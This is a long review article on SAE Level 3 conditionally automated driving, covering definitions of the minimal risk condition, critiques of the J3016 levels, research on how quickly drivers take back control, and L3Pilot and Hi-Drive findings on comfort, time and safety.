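Where the car stops also matters. In a 2022 post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith argued that if any stop counts as a minimal risk condition, a car that reliably stops when its driver fails to respond is automatically Level 4. Level 3 then "simply ceases to exist", even though its standard example has long been a car that stops without consistently reaching the shoulder.

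Smith would distinguish two kinds of minimal risk condition. The attainable condition is the best state the car can reach given all its limits, including those of its automated driving system. The expected condition is the state the car should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, with no allowance for weaknesses in that system. The expected condition is normally a stop outside the traffic lanes.

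If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic or a blizzard blocks a narrow road, stopping in the lane may satisfy both the expected and the attainable condition. If a collision with a deer destroys sensors, the car may also have to stop in its lane because it can't tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. That stop satisfies only the attainable condition, because the shoulder was available but the automated system could not get there. A manufacturer that calls its car Level 4 promises that the car will reach the expected condition, while at Level 3 the person has to achieve it.

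Smith admits that his distinction between the automated system and the rest of the car is hard to draw, since a brake actuator, for example, could belong to either. But the distinction exposes a weakness in the safe-stop reading, which treats every stop as safe. In the motorway example, only one unanswered request in 1,000 led to a crash when the car could stop safely. If the car stopped in a fast lane at night and one stop in ten ended in a crash, the woman would be no better off than if she were on call in a car with no safe stop.

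### A classification, not a safety standard

Defenders of J3016 reply that critics expect the wrong things from it. Jeremy Carlson, a colleague of MacRae and Khan, said in the same discussion that the document is "not meant to be regulation", only a common vocabulary for something that had none. *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020), which criticises the levels, quotes J3016's statement that they are "assigned, rather than measured". Smith compares removing Level 3 to removing controversial words from a dictionary. People need a name for a design that some carmakers are pursuing, whatever they think of it.

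This is a good answer to the complaint that J3016 sets no number of seconds, since a dictionary can define a bridge without saying how much weight it must carry. It is a weaker answer to the confusion about the driver's role, because J3016 does define that role and specialists still misstate it.

The vocabulary also has legal effects. Fernández Llorca (2021), in *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*, agrees that J3016 imposes no requirements but calls it a "de facto" standard that more and more legal frameworks apply. He would state the human's role at each level. At Levels 1 and 2 the system assists the driver, while at Level 3 the driver assists the system as a backup and the two share responsibility. He finds Level 3 confusing and "perhaps necessary, but not desirable" as a step towards higher automation.

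Other proposals would replace the numbers. Kim and colleagues, who held a workshop with seven specialists in 2023, suggest describing what a system can do, and where, separately from what the person must do. That would remove much of the ambiguity. But Level 3 doesn't clearly fit any of the simple public labels they offer as an example (manual driving, assisted driving, supervised automation and unsupervised automation), because a person on call isn't supervising but isn't entirely free either.

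Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute uses three modes: assisted, automated and autonomous. In the automated mode, the car is fully responsible until it prompts the driver to take over, which matches the on-call reading. Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, sorts cars by whether the driver's eyes and hands are free. According to Daokuan Lu, another of the S&P analysts, Mobileye's eyes-off category requires the car to be able to stop safely on the shoulder after a system failure. The company in effect treats the safe-stop reading as the minimum for letting drivers look away.

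### What the surveys measured

No published survey appears to ask experts to rate comfort or safety separately for each level, and the closest ones group levels together. *Highway Readiness Assessment for SAE Levels of Automation and V2X Notification* (2026) asked experts how much missing or degraded infrastructure would affect Levels 1 and 2 as one group and Levels 3 and 4 as another. The experts thought nearly every feature mattered more to the higher group, with the largest increases for detailed preloaded maps and road maintenance. Their answers suggest that eyes-off driving depends heavily on the road, but can't show whether they were thinking of a car that needs a person ready to take over.

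Hopkins and Schwanen grouped Levels 3, 4 and 5 in a Delphi study, a method that questions specialists in several rounds. They asked how soon 15% of new vehicles would have such automation and what its effects would be, and found "considerable dissensus" on both. They had trouble recruiting participants and call the findings exploratory. Some of the disagreement may come from the grouping, since one respondent could imagine a traffic-jam feature and another a lorry with nobody on board. The interviews by Gerber and colleagues cover Level 3 separately, but they are about how to keep it safe and don't compare it with Levels 2 and 4.

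Surveys of ordinary drivers do compare levels. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) found that between 2019 and 2025 American drivers came to prefer assistive technology such as Level 2, and increasingly saw it as safer. But the public may not know what the levels mean. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (2026), a study of Level 3 acceptance in 17 countries, warns that some respondents may not have known how conditional automation differs from driver assistance or driverless cars. Few may have had experience that would correct them. Novakazi and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which people could identify the two ends of the scale but confused the levels in between. In another, cited by Kim and colleagues, 92% of European consumers believed they could buy a self-driving car, though no Level 3 car had yet reached the European market.

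People who understand the definition may still be judging the products on sale rather than Level 3 itself. S&P Global (2026), for example, says Level 3 has a weak value proposition today because the systems work in narrow conditions, at low speeds and in few places. A system that worked at 130 km/h on most motorways and in most weather would remove all three limits without changing the driver's duty.

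## Can a driver who looked away take back control in time?

In experiments, most people who are awake take back control within a few seconds of an alert. They take longer to start watching the road normally again, and people who have been asleep take longer still. These delays matter most under the on-call reading of Level 3, in which safety depends on the person's response.

### The steps of a takeover

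A driver who has been reading a message has to notice the takeover request, look up, free their hands, understand the traffic, and then brake, steer or carry on while keeping the car stable. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* divides the process similarly. It calls takeover time "informative but incomplete" because the measure doesn't include how well the person drives afterwards.

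Researchers also disagree on when a takeover ends. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles and found two common definitions of takeover time. In one, the time ends when the driver is physically ready, for instance with both hands on the wheel. In the other, it ends when the driver first deliberately steers or brakes, which researchers usually take to mean turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way.

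Having hands on the wheel is weak evidence that a driver has understood the traffic. Two studies in the review found that drivers got physically ready in about the same time whatever the situation. If drivers worked out the traffic before moving their hands, a complicated scene should delay them. Liang and colleagues think the movement is largely a reflex, so they prefer the second definition. That definition also has limits, since a driver can brake deliberately without having checked what is behind.

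Some experiments require even less for a driver to count as having regained control. In *Highly automated driving*, a simulator study, people who might be reading a text had eight seconds to press a pedal, turn the wheel or push a button. Pushing the button counted as regaining control, whether or not the person had looked at the road.

A fast takeover can be a sign of danger. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links shorter takeover times to more abrupt manoeuvres, more wandering within the lane and moderately more crashes. Taking over quickly did not necessarily cause the crashes; drivers may have responded quickly because they were already in trouble.

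### What 129 studies found

The usual baseline for take-over time is an average of 2.72 seconds, measured from the alert, or from the appearance of a hazard, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. It comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total.

The 2.72-second figure is an average of 520 averages, one for each group of people and set of conditions, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one of the fastest experiments, people braked for a bright red stop sign in 0.87 seconds. In the slowest, people had a 60-second countdown and took about 20 seconds. They could presumably have moved faster, but they had no reason to. A driver with time to spare may sensibly check the mirrors and adjust the seat before taking the wheel. The average therefore doesn't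 show how much time people need, and designers shouldn't treat it as a target to beat.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same studies.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s | Statistically significant |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s | Statistically significant |
| Looking at something, hands free | +0.29 s | Statistically significant |
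| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | Statistically significant |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | Five studies or fewer |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 s | Five studies or fewer |
| A request the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s | Five studies or fewer |
| Sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 s | Five studies or fewer |

Some of these effects are less settled than the table suggests. The 51-study review found shorter takeover times in heavier traffic and longer ones after urgent requests, but Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on both points. The two reviews cover different mixes of experiments, and studies with urgent requests often differ from others in several ways. The evidence for the effect of a handheld device is stronger, because Zhang and colleagues found it with three methods of analysis.

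The average of 2.72 seconds covers only the time until the driver does something to the controls. The ten seconds that UN rules normally require before the car begins to stop may therefore be less generous than they look in comparison.

### Where drivers look after an alert

*Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2024) measured where drivers on a public ring road in Gothenburg looked before and after a request to take back control. The participants were thirty Volvo employees not directly involved in developing automated driving. A second driver did the "automated" driving with a wheel and pedals in the back seat. Participants could see his head and shoulders, but the researchers told them he was there to supervise the system.

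Participants could bring a phone or a magazine. Each received four requests to take back control, each after four to six minutes of automated driving. The alert was a tone and a message in the instrument cluster behind the steering wheel. Participants then had six seconds to switch off the automation by holding down two buttons. The researchers describe the simulated system as roughly Level 4, but it required people to take over when asked, as Level 3 does.

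| Period | Time spent looking at the road ahead (median) |
|---|---|
| Manual driving | 75% |
| Last 30 seconds of automated driving | 41% |
| First 6 seconds after the request | 34% |
| 15 to 30 seconds after the request | 71% |

The alert at first drew drivers' eyes away from the road. When it sounded, 37% of drivers were looking ahead, and one second later only 8% were. Most had turned to the instrument cluster to read the message, and after three-quarters of the requests they looked at it at least twice. Their attention to the road took at least 15 seconds to return to its normal level. At 80 km/h, a car covers about 330 m in that time.

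*Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues, 2023) appears to use data from the same drives. After 72% of requests, people looked at the instrument cluster before they put their hands on the wheel, and everyone had switched off the automation within ten seconds. So they were often responsible for driving while still paying less attention to the road than usual. A study that measured only the time until they pressed the buttons to switch off the automation would have counted these takeovers as successful despite the reduced attention.

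The 15-second figure may not show when drivers were ready to take over, though. The measure counts only looking straight ahead, so a driver who correctly checked the mirrors before a lane change would score badly. Some drivers may have been fit to drive well before the 15 seconds were up, while others may have looked at the road without taking it in.

The design of the alert also contributed to the delay. A countdown and a message in the instrument cluster can draw the driver's eyes there. Projecting them onto the windscreen might shorten the delay, but Pipkorn and colleagues warn that drivers could still read the message and miss the road behind it.

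### Phones

A phone slows a takeover mainly because it occupies the hands. Zhang and colleagues cite work showing that moving the arms from another activity to the controls takes longer than noticing and understanding the alert. Talking on the phone seems to slow drivers much less. In one experiment summarised by Liang and colleagues, young drivers in light traffic took 2.58 seconds to take back control when they had nothing else to do and 2.76 seconds during a phone conversation.

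Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices if takeovers can be urgent, and suggest a mounted or head-up display instead. This advice is relevant to General Motors' plan to let drivers use phones. An extra 1.3 seconds hardly matters before a planned exit, when the driver has plenty of warning, but it matters much more after a failure that leaves the car only a few seconds of reliable driving.

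### Repeated use

People take back control faster with practice. The meta-analysis found a one-second gain, and *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) cites two on-road studies in which takeover times fell over several rides.

The Gothenburg drivers showed no such improvement in where they looked. In the six seconds after each of the four requests, they spent between 35% and 37% of the time looking ahead. They looked at the road 57% of the time before the first request and 25% to 34% of the time before the later ones. This drop was not statistically significant because individuals varied so much. But Pipkorn and colleagues cite a simulator study with six sessions on different days, in which people came to trust the system more and watched the road less.

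An experienced user may therefore reach the controls sooner while knowing less about the traffic. They may also have learned what the tone means and no longer need to read the message. Nobody has yet established which effect is stronger after months of use, and an hour with four takeover requests is too short to show it. The practice also covers mostly routine takeovers, so it doesn't resolve Bainbridge's worry about rare and difficult ones.

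### Drowsiness and sleep

Drivers with little to do also get sleepy. *Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving*, a 2025 review of 29 experiments by Pan, Logan and colleagues, found that drowsiness tended to rise with the length of the automated drive and the level of automation. Reading or playing a game helped people stay alert, but it also made them brake later and come closer to a collision when they took back control.

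This is awkward for Level 3 because the activities that make it worth having help with one problem and aggravate another. Keeping an eye on the road improved takeovers, but a driver who does that gives up much of the free time. Pan and colleagues report that voice assistants and scheduled spells of manual driving also help. Cockram and Yu (2025), in *Small Talk, Big Impact?*, tested a voice assistant with 40 people on a test track. It used a large language model to check in with drivers and direct their attention to their surroundings. Some drivers might welcome the conversation, but it might bother those who want to watch a film.

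Younger drivers were more prone to drowsiness, while older drivers steered later in takeovers and crashed more often. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age on takeover time, which may mean that older drivers start to respond about as quickly as younger ones but have more trouble completing the takeover.

Level 3 users must not sleep, but some will. In *Misuse or abuse of automation?*, a simulator study of how people adapt to a Level 3 system, Wörle and Metz report that half of the participants slept at some point and that this impaired their takeovers. Sleeping is less dangerous in a simulator than on a motorway, so the share of users who sleep in real traffic might be much lower.

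In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) asked 24 people to sleep no more than four hours the night before so that they would fall asleep during the experiment. Participants could nap in a reclined driver's seat during automated drives of 20, 40 and 60 minutes. When an alarm sounded, they had 30 seconds to take over on a straight, empty country road.

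People woken from the lightest stage of sleep took over more slowly than people who were already awake. For people woken from deeper sleep, the delay was not statistically significant, but they made more driving errors. Their heart rates had risen while their brain activity still had features of sleep, and Tomzig and colleagues suspect that the sudden demand to drive stressed them. The researchers recommend either not waking people from deeper sleep to take over or giving them enough time to recover first.

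The time drivers need depends on whether they have to hurry. Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues (2025) let nine people nap in a simulator and then take over whenever they felt ready. Over 33 drives, they took a minute and a half on average and up to about three and a half minutes. They could surely have pressed a button sooner, but the result suggests that a warning measured in seconds will not give a sleeping driver a comfortable handover. A Level 3 car has to detect sleep and wake the driver early, or handle the situation without them.

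### Which mode is the car in?

A driver who responds in time can still fall into mode confusion. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson studied this on a city highway in Gothenburg in September 2022 (*Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, 2025). Sixteen daily commuters, all used to adaptive cruise control, spent about 45 minutes in a Volvo XC90 at up to 80 km/h. They could drive manually or use a Level 2 system. On some stretches the car also offered Level 3, and a driver hidden in the back seat then took over.

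When a Level 3 stretch ended, the car went straight to manual driving, as UN rules require. Three of the 16 people were unsure which mode they were in. Two of them had expected the car to go back to Level 2, which they had been using before. A driver who expects this may wait for the car to steer round a bend instead of steering it themselves.

All three cases came at the first request, so a little practice may prevent them. Buyers could get that practice before they drive away, but someone who borrows or rents the car might not. The sample is also so small that three out of 16 is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 4% and 46%.

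More people were confused about Level 2. Five took their hands off the wheel while using it, 11 times in all, although the test leader had told them to keep hold. In two of those instances the hands hovered nearby, as if the driver was testing the system. In the other nine, the drivers may have thought they were in Level 3, carried over a habit from it, or misunderstood the instructions. Three people did the reverse and held the wheel in Level 3, two of them the whole time. One said they were still trying to work out how the two systems differed. Drivers also tried 19 times to switch on Level 3 where it was not available.

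These errors come as much from having several levels in one car as from Level 3 itself. Kim and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who alternated between Levels 2 and 3 made more mode errors than people who had only Level 2. Kim's team doubts that better displays alone can solve the problem. A carmaker could leave out Level 2, but its customers would then have no steering assistance wherever Level 3 doesn't work, which is most places.

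Returning to Level 2 after a request would suit the two people who expected it. But in an earlier survey that Kim and colleagues mention, drivers preferred to go from Level 3 to manual driving. Manual driving at least gives the driver the same duties after every request, whatever mode came before.

The study has other limits. Everyone drove for less than an hour with researchers in the car. For safety, participants could end Level 3 only by pressing two buttons, and were not supposed to touch the brake or turn the wheel. The experiment therefore couldn't capture drivers switching the system off by accident, which is a likely source of confusion in a real car.

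### Eight driving assessors in a traffic jam

In November 2024, Bazilinskyy and colleagues took eight assessors who train new examiners at the Dutch driving test organisation into real traffic jams. Each assessor sat behind a partition in the back of a Renault Espace, with a dummy steering wheel and pedals and a screen showing the road ahead, while a professional drove from the front seat. An experimenter beside the assessor used a hidden keyboard to trigger requests to take back control, following rules based on Regulation 157. The assessors said aloud what they were thinking.

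The assessors received 88 requests to intervene, 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent. They also took over 43 times without being asked. Some took over because the car was driving slowly and leaving a large gap, which tempted other drivers to cut in. Others wanted to change lanes, to let traffic merge or to reach an exit. With few exceptions, such as one who briefly checked a phone, the assessors kept watching the traffic. The researchers conclude that the assessors treated a Level 3 system much like a Level 2 one, and that this blurs the distinction between the levels.

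The instructions weaken that conclusion. In a version of the paper that Bazilinskyy and colleagues released in 2025, the assessors' "primary task was to monitor the system" and to take over whenever they thought it necessary, though the discussion mentions that they had permission to look away. The 2026 version says that they did not have to keep their eyes on the road and only had to be ready when prompted. They may have heard both instructions, and a conscientious examiner would then probably have followed the stricter one.

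They had other reasons to watch as well. The system did not follow the navigation, so they had to notice their own exits. They also had to keep talking about what they saw, and a request came every six or seven minutes on average, which left little time to get absorbed in a book. Their watchfulness is good evidence that experts can supervise a car for an hour or so when asked, but little evidence of what a commuter would do after three months with a Level 3 car.

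The number of unprompted takeovers also depended partly on the experimenter. One of the four readily issued non-urgent requests. The others more often let a situation develop, such as a widening gap to the car in front, and the assessors took over before any request came.

When asked to take over, nearly all the assessors pressed the buttons immediately and looked for the reason while doing so or afterwards. One agreed that the takeover had been just a startle reaction. The experimenters could also issue requests at random, and the assessors were puzzled when they found no reason for one. Even though they judge driving for a living and had been watching the road, they acted before they understood why. Someone looking up from a phone would have more to catch up on.

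(A language model sorted the assessors' remarks into themes. Two other models produced broadly similar themes, although they divided them up differently.)

### Why slow drivers matter more than the average

A car has to give every driver enough time to take over, including the slowest driver on a bad day. Nobody can respond before the alert, but some people respond very late, so takeover times have a long tail. Liang and colleagues caution that basing the warning time on the average response leaves late responders too little time to avoid a hazard.

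In one experiment, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average to take back control, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.79 seconds. If the times followed a symmetrical bell curve, about one driver in 5,600 would need more than ten seconds. If they followed a log-normal curve, which has a long tail on the slow side, about one in 125 would, or 45 times as many. The shape of the curve cannot be worked out from the average. The takeovers were not urgent, so some of the slow drivers may not have hurried.

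Published averages also leave out the worst cases. Zhang and colleagues note that participants who do not respond before a simulated collision drop out of the results because they have no takeover time to record. They add that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a sleeping driver, and that their analysis cannot show how much warning is safe.

According to Liang and colleagues, takeovers improve as the warning gives drivers more time than they need, but get worse if it comes much too early. People may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long each driver will need and add a margin. That would not help with a sudden fault, and the prediction is likely to be least reliable for the unusual drivers who most need an accurate one.

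Some requests to take over will go unanswered, however long the car waits. If the car makes a request every *h* hours of automated driving and a proportion *p* go unanswered, it has to make its own safe stop once every *h*/*p* hours. The figures below are illustrative.

| Time between requests | Unanswered | The car must stop by itself |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 1 in 100 | once in 5,000 hours |
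| 50 hours | 1 in 1,000 | once in 50,000 hours |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 100 | once in 50 hours |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 | once in 500 hours |

The first row's rate is one stop per 5,000 hours of automated driving. Someone who uses the system for half an hour on 220 working days a year would take about 45 years to reach that total, and might never see the car stop. If the manufacturer had 100,000 such customers, its cars would drive 11 million automated hours a year and make 2,200 of these stops, or six a day.

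Assuming one request every 50 hours is optimistic for a traffic-jam system, because the driver has to take over whenever a jam ends. With a request every half hour, the same fleet would make about 600 stops a day after unanswered requests. Either drivers must answer routine requests almost without fail, or stopping must be safe enough to happen that often.

Unanswered requests probably cluster late at night and on long, monotonous roads, although the calculation treats them as evenly spread. Drivers are more likely to be drowsy in those conditions, and stopping in the lane is also more dangerous.

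The experiments can't show whether one in 100 is a realistic figure. In Gothenburg, 30 drivers each received four requests and responded to every one. But if one request in 100 went unanswered, there would be about a 30% chance of seeing no failures in 120 requests. The drivers also knew somebody was watching them.

### What simulators and hidden drivers can show

Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. In a simulator, researchers can put the same broken-down vehicle seven seconds ahead of every participant and count who hits it, which they could not do on a public road. But nobody gets hurt in a simulator, and Zhang and colleagues think this may make people respond less urgently. They are more confident in the direction of the effects than in the exact number of seconds. A phone probably delays drivers' responses in real cars too, though perhaps not by 1.33 seconds.

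Drivers may respond faster on real roads than in simulators, as they did in an on-road study cited by Bazilinskyy and colleagues. Liang and colleagues calculate an average response time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. Those drivers were probably testing prototypes and watching the road as part of their job, so the figure is a poor guide to how fast someone using a phone would respond.

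Wizard-of-Oz studies can put people in real traffic without waiting for a finished Level 3 system, because a human does the driving. But the car seldom makes the mistakes a machine would, and the researchers can't stage an emergency. People may also behave differently because of the setup. Pipkorn and colleagues suspect that some participants looked away for long periods, in one case about five minutes, because they could see a supervisor in the back. In the Dutch study, a form told the assessors beforehand that they would be in a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle.

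Volunteers are often unrepresentative too. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested a Level 2 system in a real vehicle with young, experienced and attentive drivers, and describes its results as relatively short reference values. Missing data can also skew results. Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran 168 simulator trials with 42 people for *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, but could analyse only 108 trials, from 27 people. If the lost trials more often involved people who were slumped or looking down, the remaining ones would make drivers seem readier than they are.

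Takeover time also cannot be measured when the car gives no alert. DEKRA (2024), a German vehicle inspection company, let people read or answer emails in a simulated Level 3 car. Participants first received either a false alarm or a takeover request with a clear reason, and in both cases they watched the traffic somewhat more afterwards. Some minutes later, the car drifted slowly towards oncoming traffic without any warning. Level 3 users are not required to watch for this, so they would respond quickly only by chance.

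Data from everyday driving would avoid many of these problems, but so far most of it comes from Level 2 cars. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that drivers of those cars often take over without any request, so researchers have no alert from which to measure response time. Measuring rare failures also takes a great deal of driving. To be 95% confident that fewer than one request in 10,000 goes unanswered, researchers would have to observe about 30,000 requests with none unanswered. If requests came once every 50 hours, that would take 1.5 million hours of Level 3 driving.

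## What drivers gain in comfort, time and safety

Level 3 drivers must accept the handover, but in return they gain comfort, time and perhaps safety. Researchers have studied these gains by surveying people who have never used such a system, giving people short drives in prototypes, and simulating crashes. The test drives provide much more evidence about comfort than about time, and the safety figures come from computer models.

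### What people expected

Much of the evidence comes from L3Pilot, a European project that ended in October 2021. It had a €68 million budget and 34 partners, including carmakers, suppliers, insurers and research institutes. As part of the project, market researchers questioned 18,631 drivers in 17 countries, some in spring 2019 and the rest in spring 2020. Nobody could yet buy a Level 3 car, so the drivers answered from a written description of one. The car would drive itself under limited conditions and let them write emails or watch videos, but it might prompt them to take over at any time.

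Nordhoff, Louw and colleagues (2022), in *Profiling the Enthusiastic, Neutral, and Sceptical Users of Conditionally Automated Cars*, sorted the respondents by whether they intended to use and buy such a car. They counted 42% as enthusiasts, 42% as neutral and 16% as sceptics. Enthusiasts made up 84% of respondents in India and 13% in Finland.

| Expected benefit | Enthusiasts | Neutral | Sceptics |
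|---|---|---|---|
| More productive travel time | 58% | 48% | 36% |
| More comfortable travel | 67% | 58% | 38% |
| Fewer accidents | 57% | 41% | 19% |

When the groups are weighted by size, about 59% of respondents expected more comfort, 50% expected more productive time and 44% expected fewer accidents. The groups disagreed most about accidents. More than a third of the sceptics thought a Level 3 car would make travel more comfortable, but fewer than a fifth thought it would make driving safer.

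Some of the enthusiasm was based on a misunderstanding. Only 42% of the enthusiasts knew that a Level 3 car cannot drive itself in all conditions, compared with 50% of the sceptics, although everyone had just read a description that said so. CORDIS's *Piloting Automated Driving on European Roads*, the European Commission's summary of the project, lists the headline figure of 42% among the main results and calls people's expectations clearly positive, while Nordhoff and colleagues call the same figure "rather low".

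In July 2026, *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* reanalyzed these answers with a different statistical model, so it does not independently confirm the earlier findings. People's intention to use a Level 3 car was associated mainly with how useful they thought it would be, whether people important to them would approve, and how much they expected to enjoy it. Ease of use mattered much less.

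The survey asked five questions about usefulness, but the analysis left out the one about using driving time for other activities because it fitted least well with the other four. The result therefore doesn't show that free time attracts people to Level 3. The answers to the remaining questions also overlapped heavily, and many respondents may simply have liked or disliked the whole idea.

The 2026 study acknowledges that it did not fully capture the views of people who had used Level 3 cars, and that acceptance may change substantially once drivers experience the handovers. L3Pilot's road tests partly fill that gap.

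### How it felt on the road

*Open Data Supplementing Information* (Weber, Hiller and colleagues, 2022) describes L3Pilot's tests of motorway systems in 70 vehicles with 481 people, of whom 338 were ordinary drivers and the rest professionals. The tests covered 400,000 km, about half of it driven manually for comparison. The cars were prototypes, and Weber and colleagues warn that production cars may behave differently. Most of the testing took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when traffic was so light that the teams had trouble finding jams. The results are therefore more informative about the faster motorway systems that carmakers are planning than about features for traffic jams.

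Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2023), in *Does users’ experience and evaluation of level 3 automated driving functions predict*, analysed questionnaires from 294 of the motorway participants, 58 of them professional safety drivers. Most had driven for 60 to 90 minutes. They rated statements from 1 to 5, and higher scores in the table always favour the system.

| What the statements covered | Average score |
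|---|---|
| Driving was not demanding, stressful or difficult | 4.33 |
| Takeover requests were clear and early enough, and takeovers felt safe | 4.23 |
| The drive felt safe, comfortable and fun, and the person trusted the system | 4.16 |
| The system behaved as expected | 3.56 |
| The person would do other things and not want to monitor the system | 3.32 |

People found the drives relaxing. They were much less sure that they would stop watching the car, with a score of 3.32, only a little above the midpoint of the scale. That score is also the least reliable in the table, because it combines just two statements and people often answered them inconsistently. Still, it suggests that people can enjoy being driven without being ready to work on a laptop.

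A more serious weakness of the comfort scores is that in five of the nine studies, with 232 of the 294 participants, people had to keep watching the road, mainly because of national traffic rules. Only the other 62 could do something else, and Lee and colleagues could not separate the two groups because L3Pilot had made the data anonymous. Most of the high ratings therefore come from people who had a Level 2 driver's duties in a car designed for Level 3. They show that supervising a capable car for an hour can be pleasant, which also counts in favour of Level 2.

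In most of the studies, participants also had help from a trained safety driver, who sat in the front passenger seat, watched for hazards and could prompt them to take over. The tests avoided snow and heavy rain, and the routes had no roadworks because the prototypes couldn't handle them. A score of 4.23 for takeovers is unsurprising under those conditions. Participants' ratings of their takeovers did not predict whether they wanted to use the system again, and Lee and colleagues think the safety driver's presence may explain that. The safety drivers were less positive about the systems than ordinary drivers were.

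However, trying a system tends to make people like it more. Lee and colleagues cite a 2018 field experiment in which people who rode in a Level 3 vehicle as passengers trusted it more afterwards and found it more useful than they had expected. People who have only read a description may therefore overestimate how uncomfortable they would be. But a first ride is a novelty, so enjoying it is weak evidence of how people would feel about the system after months of commuting.

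### Motion sickness

None of the statements in the table covered motion sickness. Around half of people say they have been motion sick or carsick at some time, although much of the evidence comes from students and young coach passengers. Passengers get carsick partly because they do not control the car, so its movements don't match what their bodies expect. A Level 3 user gives up that control too, and one who is reading a screen also can't watch the road ahead to anticipate a bend or a stop.

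Most of the L3Pilot participants were watching the road, so they probably felt sick less often than people reading or typing would have. Their ratings can't show how comfortable it is to answer a lot of emails in stop-and-go traffic.

Some activities cause more carsickness than others. A user who feels sick while working on a spreadsheet might still make a phone call or listen to an audiobook, but drivers can already do both in an ordinary car. For people prone to carsickness, losing the activities that only Level 3 makes possible is therefore a bigger drawback than the discomfort.

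### What an hour in the car is worth

Earlier questionnaires and Wizard-of-Oz studies, which Lee and colleagues summarise, found that people liked to spend automated driving time doing nothing, talking to passengers, browsing the internet, watching videos, looking at the landscape or working. An online survey in L3Pilot's *L3/L4 long-term study about user experiences* also explored which side activities drivers would prefer. Drivers can already talk to passengers, and at Level 2 they can relax a little between glances at the mirrors, so the extra gain from Level 3 is in browsing, watching videos and working.

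Level 3 will not shorten drivers' journeys. In *Efficiency and Environmental Impact Assessment*, Aittoniemi, Itkonen and colleagues (2022) simulated European motorway traffic with different shares of Level 3 cars. The simulated systems worked only in good weather, drove at up to 130 km/h and kept a gap of 1.6 seconds to the car in front, compared with just over one second for human drivers. Average travel time rose by 0.5%, or 18 seconds in an hour, when 30% of passenger cars had the system, and by 0.9% when all of them did.

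The system reduced delays in the heaviest traffic by 6% when 30% of cars had it and by 19% when all of them did. But most driving on European motorways is in light traffic, so these local gains hardly affect the total. An early buyer would notice neither effect, because the large reductions in delay depend on many other people buying the system too.

The gain in time therefore has to come from what people do in the car. Hi-Drive, the successor to L3Pilot, ran from July 2021 to November 2025 with 53 partners and tried to extend the conditions in which automated cars can drive. *Impacts of automated driving* (Lehtonen and Innamaa, 2026) includes among the project's results a factor of 0.8 for how long automated travel feels compared with manual driving. An hour of automated travel therefore feels like 48 minutes of manual driving, a perceived saving of 12 minutes.

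That is much less than the 46 free minutes in the earlier example of an hour on a motorway. Both figures can be right, since someone who spends 46 minutes on messages in a car would probably still rather be at home. By this measure, a commuter who uses the system for 110 hours a year would gain the equivalent of 22 hours.

Even the 12 minutes may be too high an estimate for Level 3. The factor is based on surveys in which commuters said they would accept longer commutes if they could work in an automated car, not on observed behavior. Hi-Drive also studied systems that work in more places than today's Level 3 features, with fewer interruptions. Lehtonen and Innamaa list takeovers, mistrust and motion sickness alongside the benefits as factors that shape the experience, and a Level 3 user has to deal with all three.

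*ADF Impact Assessment* (Weber and Page, 2021), L3Pilot's final assessment, also leaves the value of time uncertain. It recommends more research, particularly on longer and less fragmented stretches of automated driving. Sceptics raise the same concern when they complain about five-minute spells. Neither project measured how much interruptions reduce the value of that time.

These gains may also increase traffic. Weber and Page expect some people to drive more, mind rush hour less, or switch from public transport to the car. In Hi-Drive's transport model, based on Bavaria, the total hours that vehicles spend on the road rose by 5%. Someone who chooses a longer commute because it has become bearable is presumably better off, but other drivers may not be, because they face heavier traffic.

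### The crashes that models prevent

L3Pilot's safety assessment projected fewer fatal crashes on Europe's motorways and in its cities if 5%, 10% or 30% of cars had automated driving. Weber and Page point out that the assessment assumed mature, market-ready systems, not the performance of any particular prototype. It therefore estimates the effect of such systems but can't show whether engineers will manage to build them. Weber and Page found that city driving offered larger gains than motorway driving but was a much bigger technical challenge.

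CORDIS describes the results more cautiously than the project's own presentation does. It calls them "still somewhat inconclusive" because the systems were not mature enough, and says the benefits of automated driving will be small if cars can manage only good weather and simple traffic. The first Level 3 features have roughly those limits.

Hi-Drive published a more detailed estimate in November 2025. Its researchers sorted crashes from European accident databases into 33 kinds of conflict and simulated each kind with an automated car. They used one common model of the system, calibrated with data from test vehicles, and then scaled the results up to Europe's 2023 accident figures. The table shows the reduction in accidents if automated cars drove 30% of the distance travelled on roads and in conditions where the systems can work.

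| Where the accidents happen | Compared with today's traffic | Compared with traffic in which every car has the mandatory assistance systems |
|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 18–19% | 16–17% |
| City streets | about 22% | about 18% |
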